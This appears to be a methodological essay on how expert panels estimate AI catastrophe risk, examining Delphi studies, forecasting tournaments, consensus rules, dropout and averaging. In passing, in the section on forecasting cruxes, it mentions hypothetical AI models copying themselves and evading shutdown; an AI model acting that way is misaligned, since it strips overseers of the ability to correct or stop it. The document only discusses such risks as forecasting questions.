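| 1 | 30% (27–35%) | 28% (28–29%) | 42% (25–75%) | 27% (25.5–30%) |
| 2 | 43% (35–55%) | 42% (35–45%) | 27% (25–30%) | 28% (27–28%) |
| 3 | 40% (30–50%) | 39% (32–45%) | 30% (both 30%) | 30% (both 30%) |
| 4 | 52% (40–60%) | 58% (55–60%) | 34% (32–35%) | 33% (both 33%) |
| 5 | 70% (65–75%) | 72% (70–75%) | 38% (37–38%) | 38% (both 38%) |

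The two groups' estimates were about one percentage point apart at the end of the first exercise and 34 points apart at the end of the fifth. Discussion never widened the range of answers within either group. By the end of the fifth exercise, members of Group A differed by at most five points, and members of Group B all gave the same answer. The mean of all five final estimates was 58%, but nobody's estimate was within ten points of that.

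Murray and colleagues trace the split to two arguments. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so an AI model that can solve hard exercises would help them a great deal. Group B reasoned that the exercises are isolated puzzles and real attacks are messier, so solving the exercises is weak evidence of success in an attack. Both arguments are reasonable, and a panel that had heard both at length might have reached a different estimate.

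Some members' estimates show direct signs of influence from colleagues. On the fourth exercise, one member of Group A started at 40%, heard from colleagues who had said 55% and 60%, and moved to 55%. Before the fifth discussion, a member of Group B explained a first estimate of 37% by saying that, "from discussion", the resemblance to a real network should count for more than the exercise's difficulty. That estimate was supposed to be independent, but four earlier discussions had already shaped how the member thought about the question.

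The largest revision in the pilot came from a member of Group B, who began the first exercise at 75% while the other two members were at 25% and 25.5%. After the discussion this person said 30%, and then opened the second exercise at 25.1%. The discussion may have cleared up a misunderstanding, as intended, or this person may have yielded to two others who agreed. The published answers include no written rationale from this member for either exercise, so there is no way to tell which happened.

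Other evidence suggests that the experts disagreed from the start. The two people who ended up in Group B had given the two lowest first estimates on the first exercise, before anyone had discussed it. The gap was small then, but harder exercises could have widened it without group influence. On the fifth exercise, the groups' first estimates were already 32.5 points apart, and discussion added only about one point.

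Chance could also have produced the split. If five people with fixed views are randomly divided into a group of three and a group of two, the two with the lowest estimates end up in the group of two one time in ten. But the pilot's organisers don't report assigning people at random. They separated colleagues from the same organisation and put people from the public and private sectors in both groups. The two participants whose answers they discarded may also have influenced the people whose answers they kept.

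The pilot therefore suggests group convergence without proving it. Murray and colleagues note that Group B agreed more closely and propose its estimates as a conservative lower bound. This gives the agreement too much weight, because by the end Group B was two people who had been talking to each other for most of the workshop, and a third sceptic might well have given lower estimates.

The organisers could have learned more by giving each group the other's main argument in writing after the final estimates and asking for another private estimate. If Group A had then dropped from 72% to 55%, that would show its members had agreed partly because they hadn't taken the other group's argument seriously enough. If neither group had moved, readers would know that the groups still disagreed after considering each other's main argument.

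### What the MIT panel saw

The MIT Delphi avoided some of these problems because its members never met and knew each other's views only from the histograms, anonymous comments and summaries. According to Saeri and colleagues, the researchers used language models to help write the summaries, checked them, and showed them above the comments.

Members read each other's reasons. One was surprised that so few others thought the arts sector was highly exposed to toxic content. Another dismissed an argument about the causes of discrimination as hand-waving. Such disagreement is a good sign, because people who only wanted to fit in would have little reason to write it down.

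But the feedback contained far more numbers than reasons. A sample screen from the third round, on AI systems that pursue their own goals, lists only 12 comments under "Reasoning", although 125 members had claimed expertise in that risk. Members could read the histogram at a glance, but weighing a dozen comments on each of several risks could take hours, so busy members probably relied mainly on the histogram and the summary.

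A summary also has to present one view first. The one on this screen opens with "concerned experts" who predict substantial to severe harm, and near the end describes those who think AI has no goals of its own. The order may reflect how common each view was, but it could still make the second group look like an afterthought. Organisers could test this by writing two versions that differ only in order and sending each to a random half of the panel.

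Some members may have mistaken lines from the summaries, which were written with AI, for experts' comments. One member wrote that two other experts' comments stood out, and quoted the second as "Experts raise fundamental questions about how to judge harm". An expert would be unlikely to write that about fellow panellists, so it probably came from a summary. Organisers can prevent this confusion by putting summaries on a separate page, or by leaving them out when there are only a dozen comments.

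### Changing what members see and hear

The 1996 experiment supports showing panellists reasons without numbers. Organisers would have to remove figures while keeping the argument, because people put numbers in their reasons. One MIT panellist, for example, explained at length why a risk deserved 70% for substantial harm and 30% for severe harm. Organisers should also collect reasons from everyone, as Rowe and Wright tentatively recommend, not only from members with extreme answers, because two people who both say 5% may have different reasons, one of which may be wrong.

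If organisers leave out the numbers altogether, members may miss their own mistakes. A member who put the risk at 30% because of a misplaced decimal point would notice the error immediately on a histogram. Organisers can get most of both benefits by showing the reasons first, collecting a revised estimate, and only then showing the histogram and asking again. If the standard deviation of the estimates falls from 10 points to 9 after members read the reasons, and then to 5 after they see the histogram, most of the convergence came from seeing the numbers. Having a few members answer three times without feedback would show how much people change their minds anyway.

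For panels that meet, several small groups are better than one or two large ones. The benefit depends on how strongly members of a group end up resembling each other. Let *n* be the number of people on the panel, *m* the size of each group and *r* the share of the variation in final estimates that lies between groups. The panel's mean is then about as stable as the mean of

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

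independent people. With 40 people and *r* = 0.5, eight groups of five are worth about 13 independent opinions, but two groups of 20 are worth fewer than four. On the pilot's fifth exercise, almost all the variation lay between the groups, so its five experts were worth little more than two. More groups need more facilitators or more sessions, but Murray and colleagues already advise keeping groups to about five people so that everyone's opinion gets used.

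Organisers can also use the first estimates to form groups that each include people with high, middling and low answers. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found in 2006 that groups whose members disagreed beforehand made better decisions, even when nobody had started with the right answer. Mixed groups are also less likely to hear only one side. However, organisers can no longer use the groups to test what happens when similar people talk, so those with many groups could mix most of them and form the others at random.

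Anonymity can reduce deference to senior panel members, but it does much less to reduce the influence of the majority. In Seaver's experiment, members switched answers 20% of the time both under anonymous Delphi and in nominal groups, where they knew who had said what. The spread of their estimates also fell by about a quarter under both procedures. The members of each group knew one another and none was a famous professor, so there were few differences in status for anonymity to hide. Anonymity may help more on an AI panel that includes a laboratory head and that person's junior colleagues. It also hides useful information, such as whether a claim about malware comes from someone who analyses it for a living, but organisers can describe members' relevant experience without naming them.

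Agreement is a bigger concern when the rules require it. The groups that Seaver told to reach consensus reduced the spread of their members' estimates by 53%, about twice as much as the other groups, but didn't score any better. IDEA doesn't require agreement, and members who kept quiet about their disagreement can express it in their private final estimates.

Some organisers appoint a critic to argue against whatever the group seems to believe. The evidence for this practice is weaker than its popularity suggests. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people who really disagreed prompted more original thinking than appointed critics did. Members may discount objections from someone assigned to make them. An appointed critic is still worth having when everyone's first estimates are close together, but inviting a real sceptic is better if one is available.

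Facilitators can also look for disagreement. Garold Stasser and William Titus showed in 1985 that groups tend to discuss what all their members already know and neglect facts that only one person has. A facilitator can counter this by asking each person for one piece of evidence that nobody has mentioned, and starting with the members whose estimates are furthest from the middle. This takes time, and the pilot's short discussions left only 75 seconds for each of the four people in Group A, which is barely enough to explain one's own estimate, let alone question someone else's.

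## Deciding whether the panel agrees

After the last round, Delphi organisers usually report which questions the panel agreed on, but there is no standard rule for deciding this. *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences*, an overview of earlier reviews, cites one review that found 11 different statistical definitions of consensus, and another that found studies requiring anywhere from 20% to 100% of members to agree. According to *Use of Delphi in health sciences research*, about a quarter of Delphi studies never define consensus. This evidence comes from medicine, where panels mostly rate statements on short scales, but the organisers of the MIT Delphi on AI risk drew on the same literature for their own rule.

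### Tests that a divided panel can pass

The most common test is percentage agreement, in which organisers declare consensus if enough members give the same rating, or one of a few neighbouring ratings. Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, found this test in 81% of the 287 studies they reviewed, usually with a cut-off of 70%, 75% or 80%. Suppose 100 people rate a danger from 1 to 5 and the cut-off is 75%. If 75 of them answer 5 and 25 answer 1, the panel has reached consensus, although a quarter of its members see almost no danger.

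Scale length also affects the result. Schifano and Niederberger describe a comparison of three-, five- and nine-point scales, all with a 75% cut-off. The researchers found the most consensus on the nine-point scale and the least on the five-point scale, but the number of neighbouring points they counted as agreement also differed between scales.

Other organisers use the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the answers, and often declare consensus if it is 1 or less on a five-point scale. Kirschbaum, Barnett and Cross (2019) adopted this rule in *Q sample construction* even though they did not find it in its supposed sources. Two of the studies cited for it had used a different measure, equal to half the interquartile range, and neither reported using a five-point scale. Another source mentions only a range of 2 on a ten-point scale.

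For estimates of catastrophe, the bigger problem is that the interquartile range leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the panel. Suppose that 76 of 100 members put the risk at 2% and the other 24 put it at 60%. The interquartile range is zero, which looks like perfect agreement, but the mean is 15.9%, and the 24 dissenters account for 14.4 points of it. The range can also hide disagreement about small probabilities. If the middle half of the answers runs from 0.01% to 1%, the range is less than one percentage point, but the highest of those answers is 100 times the lowest.

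Organisers can also test for stability by comparing each round with the one before and stopping when the answers barely change. Stability is a sensible reason to stop, but it is not evidence of agreement. If half the panel says 1% and the other half says 30% in every round, the answers are stable. A stable average can also hide a lot of movement, for instance if ten members go from 5% to 15% while ten others go from 15% to 5%.

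### The MIT panel's rule

Saeri and colleagues set a two-part rule for agreement on the questions about how vulnerable various groups and industries are to each risk, and how responsible each group is for dealing with it. At least 90% of the answers had to be within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than a set share had to be exactly on the median. That share is 60% in the main text but 50% in the supplement, and the notes to the charts mention only the 90% condition. Saeri and colleagues also considered rules based on the interquartile range and on stability, but thought readers would find those harder to interpret.

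The difference can decide whether a panel has reached consensus, as two invented panels of 100 people show.

| Answers | Within one point of the median | On the median | Chart notes | Supplement | Main text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 fives, 40 fours, 8 threes | 92% | 52% | Consensus | Consensus | No consensus |
| 30 fives, 35 fours, 30 threes, 5 twos | 95% | 35% | Consensus | No consensus | No consensus |

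It isn't clear which version the organisers used for their published counts, but they have released the data, so anyone could recount.

They report that 81% of the items with a median of "extremely vulnerable" (a 5) reached consensus, compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable" (a 3). They conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable. However, much of this contrast could arise because ratings have less room to spread at the ends of the scale.

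One reason is that the median can be 5 only if more than half the members answered 5, so every item with that median meets the supplement's 50% condition. An item with a median of 3 may not meet it. If 49 people answer 2, two answer 3 and 49 answer 4, the median is 3 even though only 2% of them chose it.

The other reason is that members cannot give a rating of 6. Suppose their opinions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, and everyone rounds to the nearest available rating.

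| Centre of opinion | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Within one point of the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7% | 24% | 38% | 24% | 7% | 87% |
| 5 | 0% | 1% | 6% | 24% | 69% | 93% |

Opinions are equally spread out in both panels, but the one centred on 5 passes every version of the rule and the one centred on 3 fails every version. This happens because the scale records the upper half of opinions in the panel centred on 5 as a single answer. Under the main text's rule, a panel centred on 5 can pass with a standard deviation of up to 1.17 points, compared with 0.59 for a panel centred on 3.

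Members may still agree more about the extremes. Most very likely agree that national security is exposed to AI-designed weapons. But the 81% and 14% are weak evidence for a general pattern. Organisers could test for one by giving a random half of the panel a scale with more room at the top, so that fewer people choose the highest point.

### No consensus rule for catastrophe

Saeri and colleagues set no consensus rule for the probabilities of catastrophe, which are the study's most quoted results. They judged that the usual thresholds don't suit answers spread over five levels of severity, so they reported averages instead. No stated test therefore shows that the panel agreed that 18 risks each have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe.

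Members disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues write that experts "diverge sharply" on it, even though overall severity scores clustered around "substantial", the middle level. This can happen because each score is an average of the five levels, weighted by the probability the member gives each one. A member who is certain that the harm will be substantial scores 3 out of 5 and gives catastrophe a probability of 0%. A member who sees an even chance of negligible and catastrophic harm also scores 3, but gives catastrophe a probability of 50%.

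The published confidence interval gives a rough idea of how far apart members were. For dangerous capabilities, an interval of 16.9% to 26.4% with about 120 members implies that individual answers had a standard deviation of roughly 25 percentage points. It would be much smaller if everyone had seen a moderate risk, and about 41 points if a fifth of the panel had been certain of catastrophe and the rest had ruled it out. Since no answer can be below 0%, a standard deviation larger than the mean of 21.5% suggests that many members answered well below the mean and a minority far above it.

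The study's main chart doesn't show this, because its curves are averages over all members.

### Two groups that kept disagreeing

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash prizes. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that persuasion was nevertheless "largely a wash". In some discussions, one participant pointed out a fact that another had missed, and the second revised their forecast. In others, a specialist cited Toby Ord's estimate, a superforecaster replied that it was only one philosopher's opinion, and the argument went no further.

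The tournament had weaknesses. Participants debated on an online platform, with no required calls and nobody to help them find the source of a disagreement. They also had 59 questions to cover. One participant reported that only about a third of his group joined the discussion.

The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a smaller and more intensive study, which Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues (2024) describe in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why and what evidence would change their minds. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants read background material, debated online and met on video calls, with help from moderators. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

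They estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy of under $1 trillion a year. The table shows the medians in both studies, but the tournament's figures are for extinction only.

| Study | Group | Before | After | Gap in percentage points | Ratio between groups |
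|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament | AI specialists | 6% | 3% | 5.5, then 2.6 | 12, then 8 |
| | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% | | |
| Adversarial collaboration | Worried | 25% | 20% | 24.9, then 19.9 | 250, then 167 |
| | Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | | |

The tournament's gap halved in percentage points, although both groups became less worried and the superforecasters moved further from the specialists' original view. The gap narrowed only because the specialists' median fell by more. Karger doubts that the change means much. It is statistically significant if the forecasts are independent, which is questionable after months of discussion, and the specialists may have been reacting to news about AI safety.

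News probably explains part of the change in the adversarial collaboration as well. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed this to the attention AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023.

The participants also searched for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would shift people's views about 2100. One of the best was the question about AI models copying themselves and evading shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

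Even learning whether an informative event has happened usually changes people's estimates only slightly. In one of the study's illustrations, a worried participant puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of some reassuring development by 2030. If it happens, the estimate drops to 6.2%. If it doesn't, which the participant considers 80% likely, the estimate rises only to 29.7%.

By the end, the two groups still disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinctions of large mammals that followed the arrival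 of humans.

### Failed exchange or different worldviews

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann that helps identify what could keep the groups apart. If rational people start from identical priors (the probabilities they hold before seeing any evidence), and their current estimates and rationality are common knowledge among them, they must reach the same estimate. People who still disagree must therefore fail to meet at least one of these conditions. They may not have taken in or trusted what the other side knows, in which case a better procedure could help. Or they may have started from different priors, in which case the procedure worked well if it revealed this.

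Knowledge probably failed to spread in the tournament. Many people barely took part, and the specialists later proved more accurate than the superforecasters about AI progress. If the specialists had passed on what they knew, the superforecasters should have done about as well.

This explanation fits the adversarial collaboration less well. Participants spent 25 to 100 hours on it, and each group could accurately summarise the other's arguments. Karger sees no evidence that they would have agreed after 1,000 hours. Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the worried group was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, whereas the sceptics wanted real demonstrations of danger. Explaining a theoretical argument again is unlikely to persuade someone who distrusts such arguments.

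Different worldviews are therefore the better explanation for the disagreement in the smaller study, though not a complete one. Someone can summarise an argument perfectly and still give it too little weight. Participants also seem to rely on people they trust, since one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because a change of mind among peers would signal important new information, but they can't rule out conformity, in which case some of the apparent difference in worldviews would be loyalty to a group.

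Organisers could separate the two explanations by adding questions about little-known facts, such as how an existing AI model performed in a recent safety test, and having members answer them before and after the debate. If the groups came to agree on the facts but stayed just as far apart on the risk of extinction by 2100, lack of knowledge would be a poor explanation for the gap. If they still disagreed on the facts, the debate would have failed to settle questions much easier than the risk of extinction.

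### Reporting agreement honestly

Organisers should choose their consensus rule before the first round. If they choose it after seeing answers like the 52 fives, 40 fours and 8 threes, they can decide whether the panel agreed by their choice of rule. *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences* cites a review of 100 studies in which 89% had set the rule in advance, but in three other reviews the share was between 43% and 47%.

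The plan should also cover questions on which members disagree. *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults*, a British Delphi study, is a good model. Its organisers declared consensus at 85% agreement and put statements with 70% to 85% to the panel again. They reported the statements that never reached consensus as areas of divergence. It is better not to require consensus before a study can end, because some members may go along with the majority just to be finished, as Schifano and Niederberger warn.

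For probabilities, a rule based on ratios makes more sense than one based on percentage points. Organisers could require at least 80% of members' estimates to be within a factor of three of the median. If the median is 3%, the range is 1% to 9%. The panel with 76 members at 2% and 24 at 60% had an interquartile range of zero but would fail this test.

No rule for deciding whether a panel agrees can replace a chart with one dot for each member's answer. The chart takes a few minutes to make, and readers can see at once whether a mean of 12% is close to most members' answers or falls in a gap between two groups.

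Statistical tests can check whether an apparent gap is due to more than chance. The dip test, which John and Pamela Hartigan published in 1985, measures how far the answers depart from the closest distribution with a single peak. It needs a fairly large panel, since a handful of answers will often form two clumps by chance.

The result can also depend on the scale. At the end of the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' estimates ran from 0.0001% to 2% and the worried group's from 2.4% to 55%, with hardly any gap between the two ranges. On a percentage scale, the sceptics look almost unanimous and the worried group divided. On a logarithmic scale, the sceptics look more divided, because their estimates differ by a factor of 20,000 and the worried group's by a factor of 23. Organisers should therefore run the test on both scales. If they picked people for their opposing views, as happened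 here, even a clear split wouldn't show that the whole field has two camps.

Clusters are more convincing if the people in them also share reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, the study's public data and code, includes each anonymous participant's forecasts of the risk under different answers to the cruxes. Researchers can use these forecasts to check whether people with similar estimates would change their minds over the same events.

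Other panels could collect this information with one more question. After the last round, organisers would show each member an anonymous estimate far from their own, with its rationale, and ask what explains the difference. The member might point to the definition of the catastrophe, a disputed fact, a forecast of how governments will react, or distrust of a type of argument. Organisers could use the answers to decide what to do next, such as fixing a definition or looking up a fact. In their own results, Saeri and colleagues similarly consider disagreement about who is vulnerable to be largely factual, and disagreement about who is responsible to be largely a matter of values, which more data won't settle.

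They also suggest that adversarial collaboration may resolve disagreements that their Delphi could not. The evidence for this is mixed. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) reports on 29 scholars who had completed such projects in various fields. About 34% said they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. The projects more often improved the scholars' understanding of the problem than produced a winner. Scholars who gave up on a project weren't in the sample, so these results are probably optimistic.

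AI risk is also a difficult case for adversarial collaboration. Heterodox Academy's *The Adversarial Collaboration Method for Research and Scholarship* warns that the method is likely to be less effective when the sides disagree about what counts as valid evidence, which was one of the main differences between the sceptics and the worried group. A collaboration on AI catastrophe is therefore more likely to explain a disagreement than to end it.

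Karger suggests also asking what the groups would do. People who disagree about the risk by a factor of ten or more might still support the same law on liability for AI companies. One of the sceptics wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to depend on whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%. A few questions about specific policies would show whether a divided panel agrees on what to do.

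## Members who drop out

A panel can move closer to consensus without anyone changing their mind if the members who disagree stop answering. Unlike people who decline the initial invitation, those who leave between rounds have usually seen the other members' answers, so their decision to leave can depend on how far their own answers are from everyone else's.

### When departures change the result

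Attrition doesn't bias a panel's average if members' reasons for leaving are unrelated to their views. If a fifth of the panel leaves because of illness or family emergencies, the remaining members are as likely to average too high as too low, and the estimate only becomes less precise. When a panel shrinks from 272 people to 214, as the MIT Delphi did, its confidence interval widens by about 13%.

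Suppose 15 members of a 20-person panel put a risk at 5% and the other five put it at 40%. After seeing the first results, four of the five who said 40% leave, and so does one who said 5%. Everyone who stays repeats their first answer.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Members who say 5% | 15 | 14 |
| Members who say 40% | 5 | 1 |
| Mean | 13.8% | 7.3% |
| Standard deviation | 15 points | 9 points |
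| Share of members within a factor of three of the median | 75% | 93% |

The mean has almost halved, and the panel now passes a consensus test that requires 80% of members' estimates to be within a factor of three of the median. Organisers who looked only at the totals for each round would conclude that feedback had led members to agree.

Dropout can shift a panel's average even when members don't leave because of their views. If engineers at AI companies have less free time than academics and also see the risk differently, a long questionnaire will shift the average by driving out the engineers. In the MIT study, members entered 38 numbers for every risk in which they claimed expertise. The average member claimed about eight risks and so had to enter roughly 320 numbers in the first round. Members with the broadest expertise had the most to enter, so the workload could have driven out generalists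 and kept people who study one or two dangers.

Delphi organisers can also give dissenters extra work by asking only members with unusual answers to explain themselves. If most of the panel says about 5%, a member who says 40% has to write a defence while the rest move on to the next question.

### Whether dissenters leave more often

The most direct evidence is M. J. Bardecki's 1984 report that Delphi panellists with extreme views were more likely to drop out than those close to the group's average. In their 1999 review, Rowe and Wright infer from this that attrition may produce some of the consensus that Delphi studies report. But they note that Bardecki didn't describe the study fully, and one partly documented study can't show how often this happens.

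The COMET Handbook, a 2017 guide to choosing the outcomes that clinical trials should measure, warns that a Delphi study may overstate consensus if members with minority opinions drop out. This warning is a reason to check for the problem, but it doesn't show how common the problem is.

The evidence on workload is better. In 2019, Elizabeth Gargon and colleagues compared about 30 medical Delphi studies of this kind and found lower response rates in those with more items or larger panels. They didn't assign questionnaire lengths at random, so the studies with more items may have differed in other ways too. Their result also doesn't show whether the people who left disagreed with those who stayed.

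Dropouts are a particular concern for AI panels because few people are qualified to join them. Hsu and Sandford (2007) argue in *Minimizing Non-Response in The Delphi Process* that scarce experts and small panels make response rates in later rounds critical to a Delphi study's validity. If two members leave a panel of nine, it loses more than a fifth of its opinions and may be unable to find replacements.

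### Losses in the AI panels

| Panel | Started | Finished | Loss | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Delphi | 272 | 214 | 21% | 3 rounds over 3 months |
| Tournament: superforecasters | 89 | 72 | 19% | 4 stages over 4 months |
| Tournament: specialists | 80 | 39 | 51% | 4 stages over 4 months |
| SaferAI malware pilot | 9 | 7 | 22% | 2 hours |

The numbers of people who finished the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament come from the 2025 article on the tournament, as quoted in *Deep Analysis*, an unverified, machine-written comparison of that article with the tournament's 2023 report. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the AI results lists 80 superforecasters and 89 specialists at the start. These two numbers are probably swapped, because the full report lists 80 specialists by field, and the dropout rates one reader gives, 19% and 51%, match the finishing numbers only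 if 89 superforecasters started.

Specialists were more than twice as likely to leave, perhaps because fewer of them enter forecasting tournaments as a hobby. One participant said they stayed because they had made a commitment, wanted to see more forecasting in the world, and wanted the money.

Losses this uneven would have lowered a combined average. If everyone had given their group's median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100, which was 6% for specialists and 1% for superforecasters, the average would have been 3.4% across all 169 people and 2.8% across the 111 who finished. The organisers avoided this by reporting the two groups separately, but that can't correct for differences between the specialists who left and those who stayed.

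According to *Deep Analysis*, the article includes data from people who dropped out "in relevant analyses". The median forecast for extinction from AI seems to include such data, because it comes from about 30 of the 32 AI specialists who started, while only 39 specialists of any kind finished. Some of the "final" forecasts may therefore be months older than others.

Dropout may partly explain the tournament's best-known puzzle, Karger and colleagues' finding that neither side materially changed the other's views. Specialists who left before the groups merged never took part in the debate between them. The organisers could test how much dropout contributed by measuring the change in views among only the 111 people who finished. *Deep Analysis* found no formal analysis of attrition in the article, although reviewers for the Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, had raised the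 issue.

Even the 111 may overstate how many people took part in the whole debate, because someone who submits a last forecast without reading the arguments is still counted as a full participant. One participant recalled that by the time superforecasters and specialists could talk to each other, they had been working for months and no longer had to post on the forum. Another gradually lost motivation because the tournament demanded so much effort.

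Of the 272 members of Saeri and colleagues' panel, 79% stayed for all three rounds. Saeri and colleagues don't explain in their methods section what they did with the earlier answers of the 58 who left, but they probably kept them. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, and these counts match the number of members, including those who left, who claimed expertise in each one. If they did keep the answers, dissenters who left still counted towards the averages, and attrition can't have created agreement the way it did in the invented panel of 20.

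Keeping the old answers of people who left can skew the average, because the later rounds might have changed their minds. Suppose the stayers lower their average from 24% to 20% after reading each other's reasons, and the 58 leavers also started at 24%. The published average would be 20.9%, although the whole panel might have reached 20% if everyone had stayed. This error is fairly small, and usually smaller than the error from deleting the answers of a group of dissenters.

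In SaferAI's pilot, Murray and colleagues invited 20 experts. Eleven accepted, but two of them could not attend and two more had to leave after the first hour. The organisers also excluded the answers of two people who had misread the question. According to the text, seven experts answered everything, but only five of the seven listed in the appendix did. These figures are consistent if seven of the nine who attended finished, and the appendix omits the two of them whose answers the organisers excluded. The published estimates for the three hardest exercises would then come from five people, a quarter of those invited.

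The appendix lists answers from seven experts. On the second exercise, the last one that all seven answered, the final answers of the two who later left averaged 34.5%, and those of the five who stayed averaged 36%. One of the two who left was the member whose estimate fell from 75% to 30% after the first discussion. The other's estimates were unremarkable, and the paper doesn't suggest that either left over a disagreement.

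Their departure shows how changing membership can hide a trend. Among the five people who answered both the first exercise and the harder third one, the mean first answer rose from 28.5% to 36.0%. The overall mean rose only from 35.1% to 36.0%, because the first figure also included the two people who left, whose answers were higher on average.

### Answers that organisers exclude

Excluding a member's answers affects the average just as that member's departure would, but the organisers choose whom to exclude. Murray and colleagues had a good reason to exclude the two experts, because conversations after the workshop confirmed that they had answered a different question. The researchers noticed the problem mainly in estimates for the early exercises. A member who misreads a question but gives a typical answer is much less likely to be noticed, so this kind of check can remove unusual answers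 and leave equally mistaken ones in the data.

The appendix doesn't include the excluded answers. The five remaining experts' final estimates for the hardest exercise average 58%. If the other two had understood the question and answered anywhere from the 25% baseline to 100%, the average of all seven would have been between 49% and 70%.

A fairer test is to ask every member to describe, in one sentence, the event whose probability they are estimating. Someone who can't see the estimates then judges whether each description is right. Members who have misunderstood can answer again during the study, which is better than losing them afterwards.

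Contradictory answers are easier to handle. One tournament participant recalled people who gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is inconsistent because anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. An online form can reject such a pair immediately, whether the numbers are 2% and 1% or 60% and 50%. If organisers still need to exclude anyone, they should write down the exclusion rule before the first round and publish the results with and without the excluded answers.

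### How far missing members could move the average

When organisers have no usable answers from the people who left, they can still calculate limits. Suppose that the 214 people who completed a panel like MIT's average 20%, and that the other 58 could have averaged anything from 0% to 50%. The full panel's mean then lies between

(214 × 20% + 58 × 0%) / 272 = 15.7%

and

(214 × 20% + 58 × 50%) / 272 = 26.4%.

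The distance between the limits equals the share of members missing times the range allowed for their average. Here that is 21% of 50 points, or about 11. If half the panel had left, as happened with the tournament's specialists, it would have been about 25 points. A larger panel with the same dropout rate would have limits just as far apart.

The 50% upper limit is a judgement, and organisers should explain it. If they assumed that the leavers' average could be as high as 100%, the full panel's mean could be as high as 37.1%.

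The full panel's median can be bounded without such an assumption as long as most members stay. With 58 of 272 missing, it must fall between about the 37th and the 64th percentile of the completers' answers, however extreme the leavers' views are. Once more than half have left, the remaining answers place no limit on the median. This would have happened with the tournament's specialists, 41 of whom left, if the organisers had discarded the leavers' earlier forecasts.

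Leavers' first-round answers narrow the limits a great deal. Suppose the 58 leavers averaged 26% in the first round, and the organisers assume that further rounds would have lowered that average by at most ten points or raised it by at most five. The leavers' final average would then be between 16% and 31%, and the full panel's mean between 19.1% and 22.3%. This reduces the uncertainty from 11 points to about three, and the organisers only need to keep the first-round data.

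### Keeping members and learning about those who leave

Asking fewer questions is the remedy with the best support. In a 2009 review of randomised trials, Phil Edwards and colleagues found that shorter postal questionnaires raised the odds of a reply by about 64%. Those trials measured whether people replied at all, so the finding only partly applies to a third Delphi round, but Gargon's comparison supports the same conclusion. A study like MIT's could let members claim as many risks as they like and then assign each person at most five. The first round would then require no more than 190 numbers from each member. Each risk would have fewer raters, so the estimates would have more random error but less bias.

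In the same review, payment raised the odds of a reply by about 87%. It makes sense to pay panel members part of their fee after each round and a larger part after the last. But payment can also retain members who have stopped thinking about the questions, particularly if the form already contains their earlier answers, so it may improve completion rates more than estimates.

Less evidence supports shortening the gaps between rounds. One superforecaster thought the tournament's debates had reached sharply diminishing returns after a couple of weeks, yet they went on for nearly three months. Busy specialists may still need a fortnight to find a free afternoon, so organisers who allow only three days could lose the people they most want to keep. Organisers could test this by randomly giving half the panel a shorter deadline and comparing dropout and comment length between the two halves.

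Organisers should compare the first-round answers of members who leave and members who stay. The comparison should cover how far each group's answers were from the panel's median, as well as each group's average. If two leavers said 0% and 40% and two stayers both said 20%, the averages would match, but the departures would make the panel look more united. The published MIT results include no such comparison, but Saeri and colleagues have released their data, so others could attempt one.

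Comparing leavers' and stayers' answers on a single risk could easily miss a real difference. Of the 120 people who claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities, about 26 would have left if their dropout rate matched the panel's. If answers were as spread out as those in the MIT study, the 95% margin of error on the difference between leavers and stayers would be about 11 percentage points. The comparison would often miss a true gap of ten points, which is enough to shift the average by two points. Organisers would learn more by combining the comparisons for all the risks.

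Organisers also can't tell from first-round answers what happened afterwards. A member may read the feedback, become much more worried, decide the study is a waste of time and leave. A short exit form could ask for one updated estimate and a reason for leaving, such as lack of time, confusing questions or feeling that the others weren't listening. Many leavers will ignore the form, so organisers should mention it at the start and pay members separately for completing it.

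Any claim that a panel converged should be based on estimates from the same people in every round. In the invented panel of 20, the 15 who stayed had a mean of 7.3% in both rounds because none of them changed their estimate. Organisers should report that comparison alongside the first-round mean for everyone who joined, 13.8%, because the stayers' figure alone leaves out four of the five members who thought the risk was high.

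## Combining the answers into one number

After the last round, organisers usually combine the answers into a single figure, and the formula they choose can change the result several-fold. In the 2023 survey of AI authors, the same replies gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16%. Saeri and colleagues published means for the MIT Delphi, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute published medians for its tournament. Part of the gap between those two studies may therefore come from how they averaged the answers.

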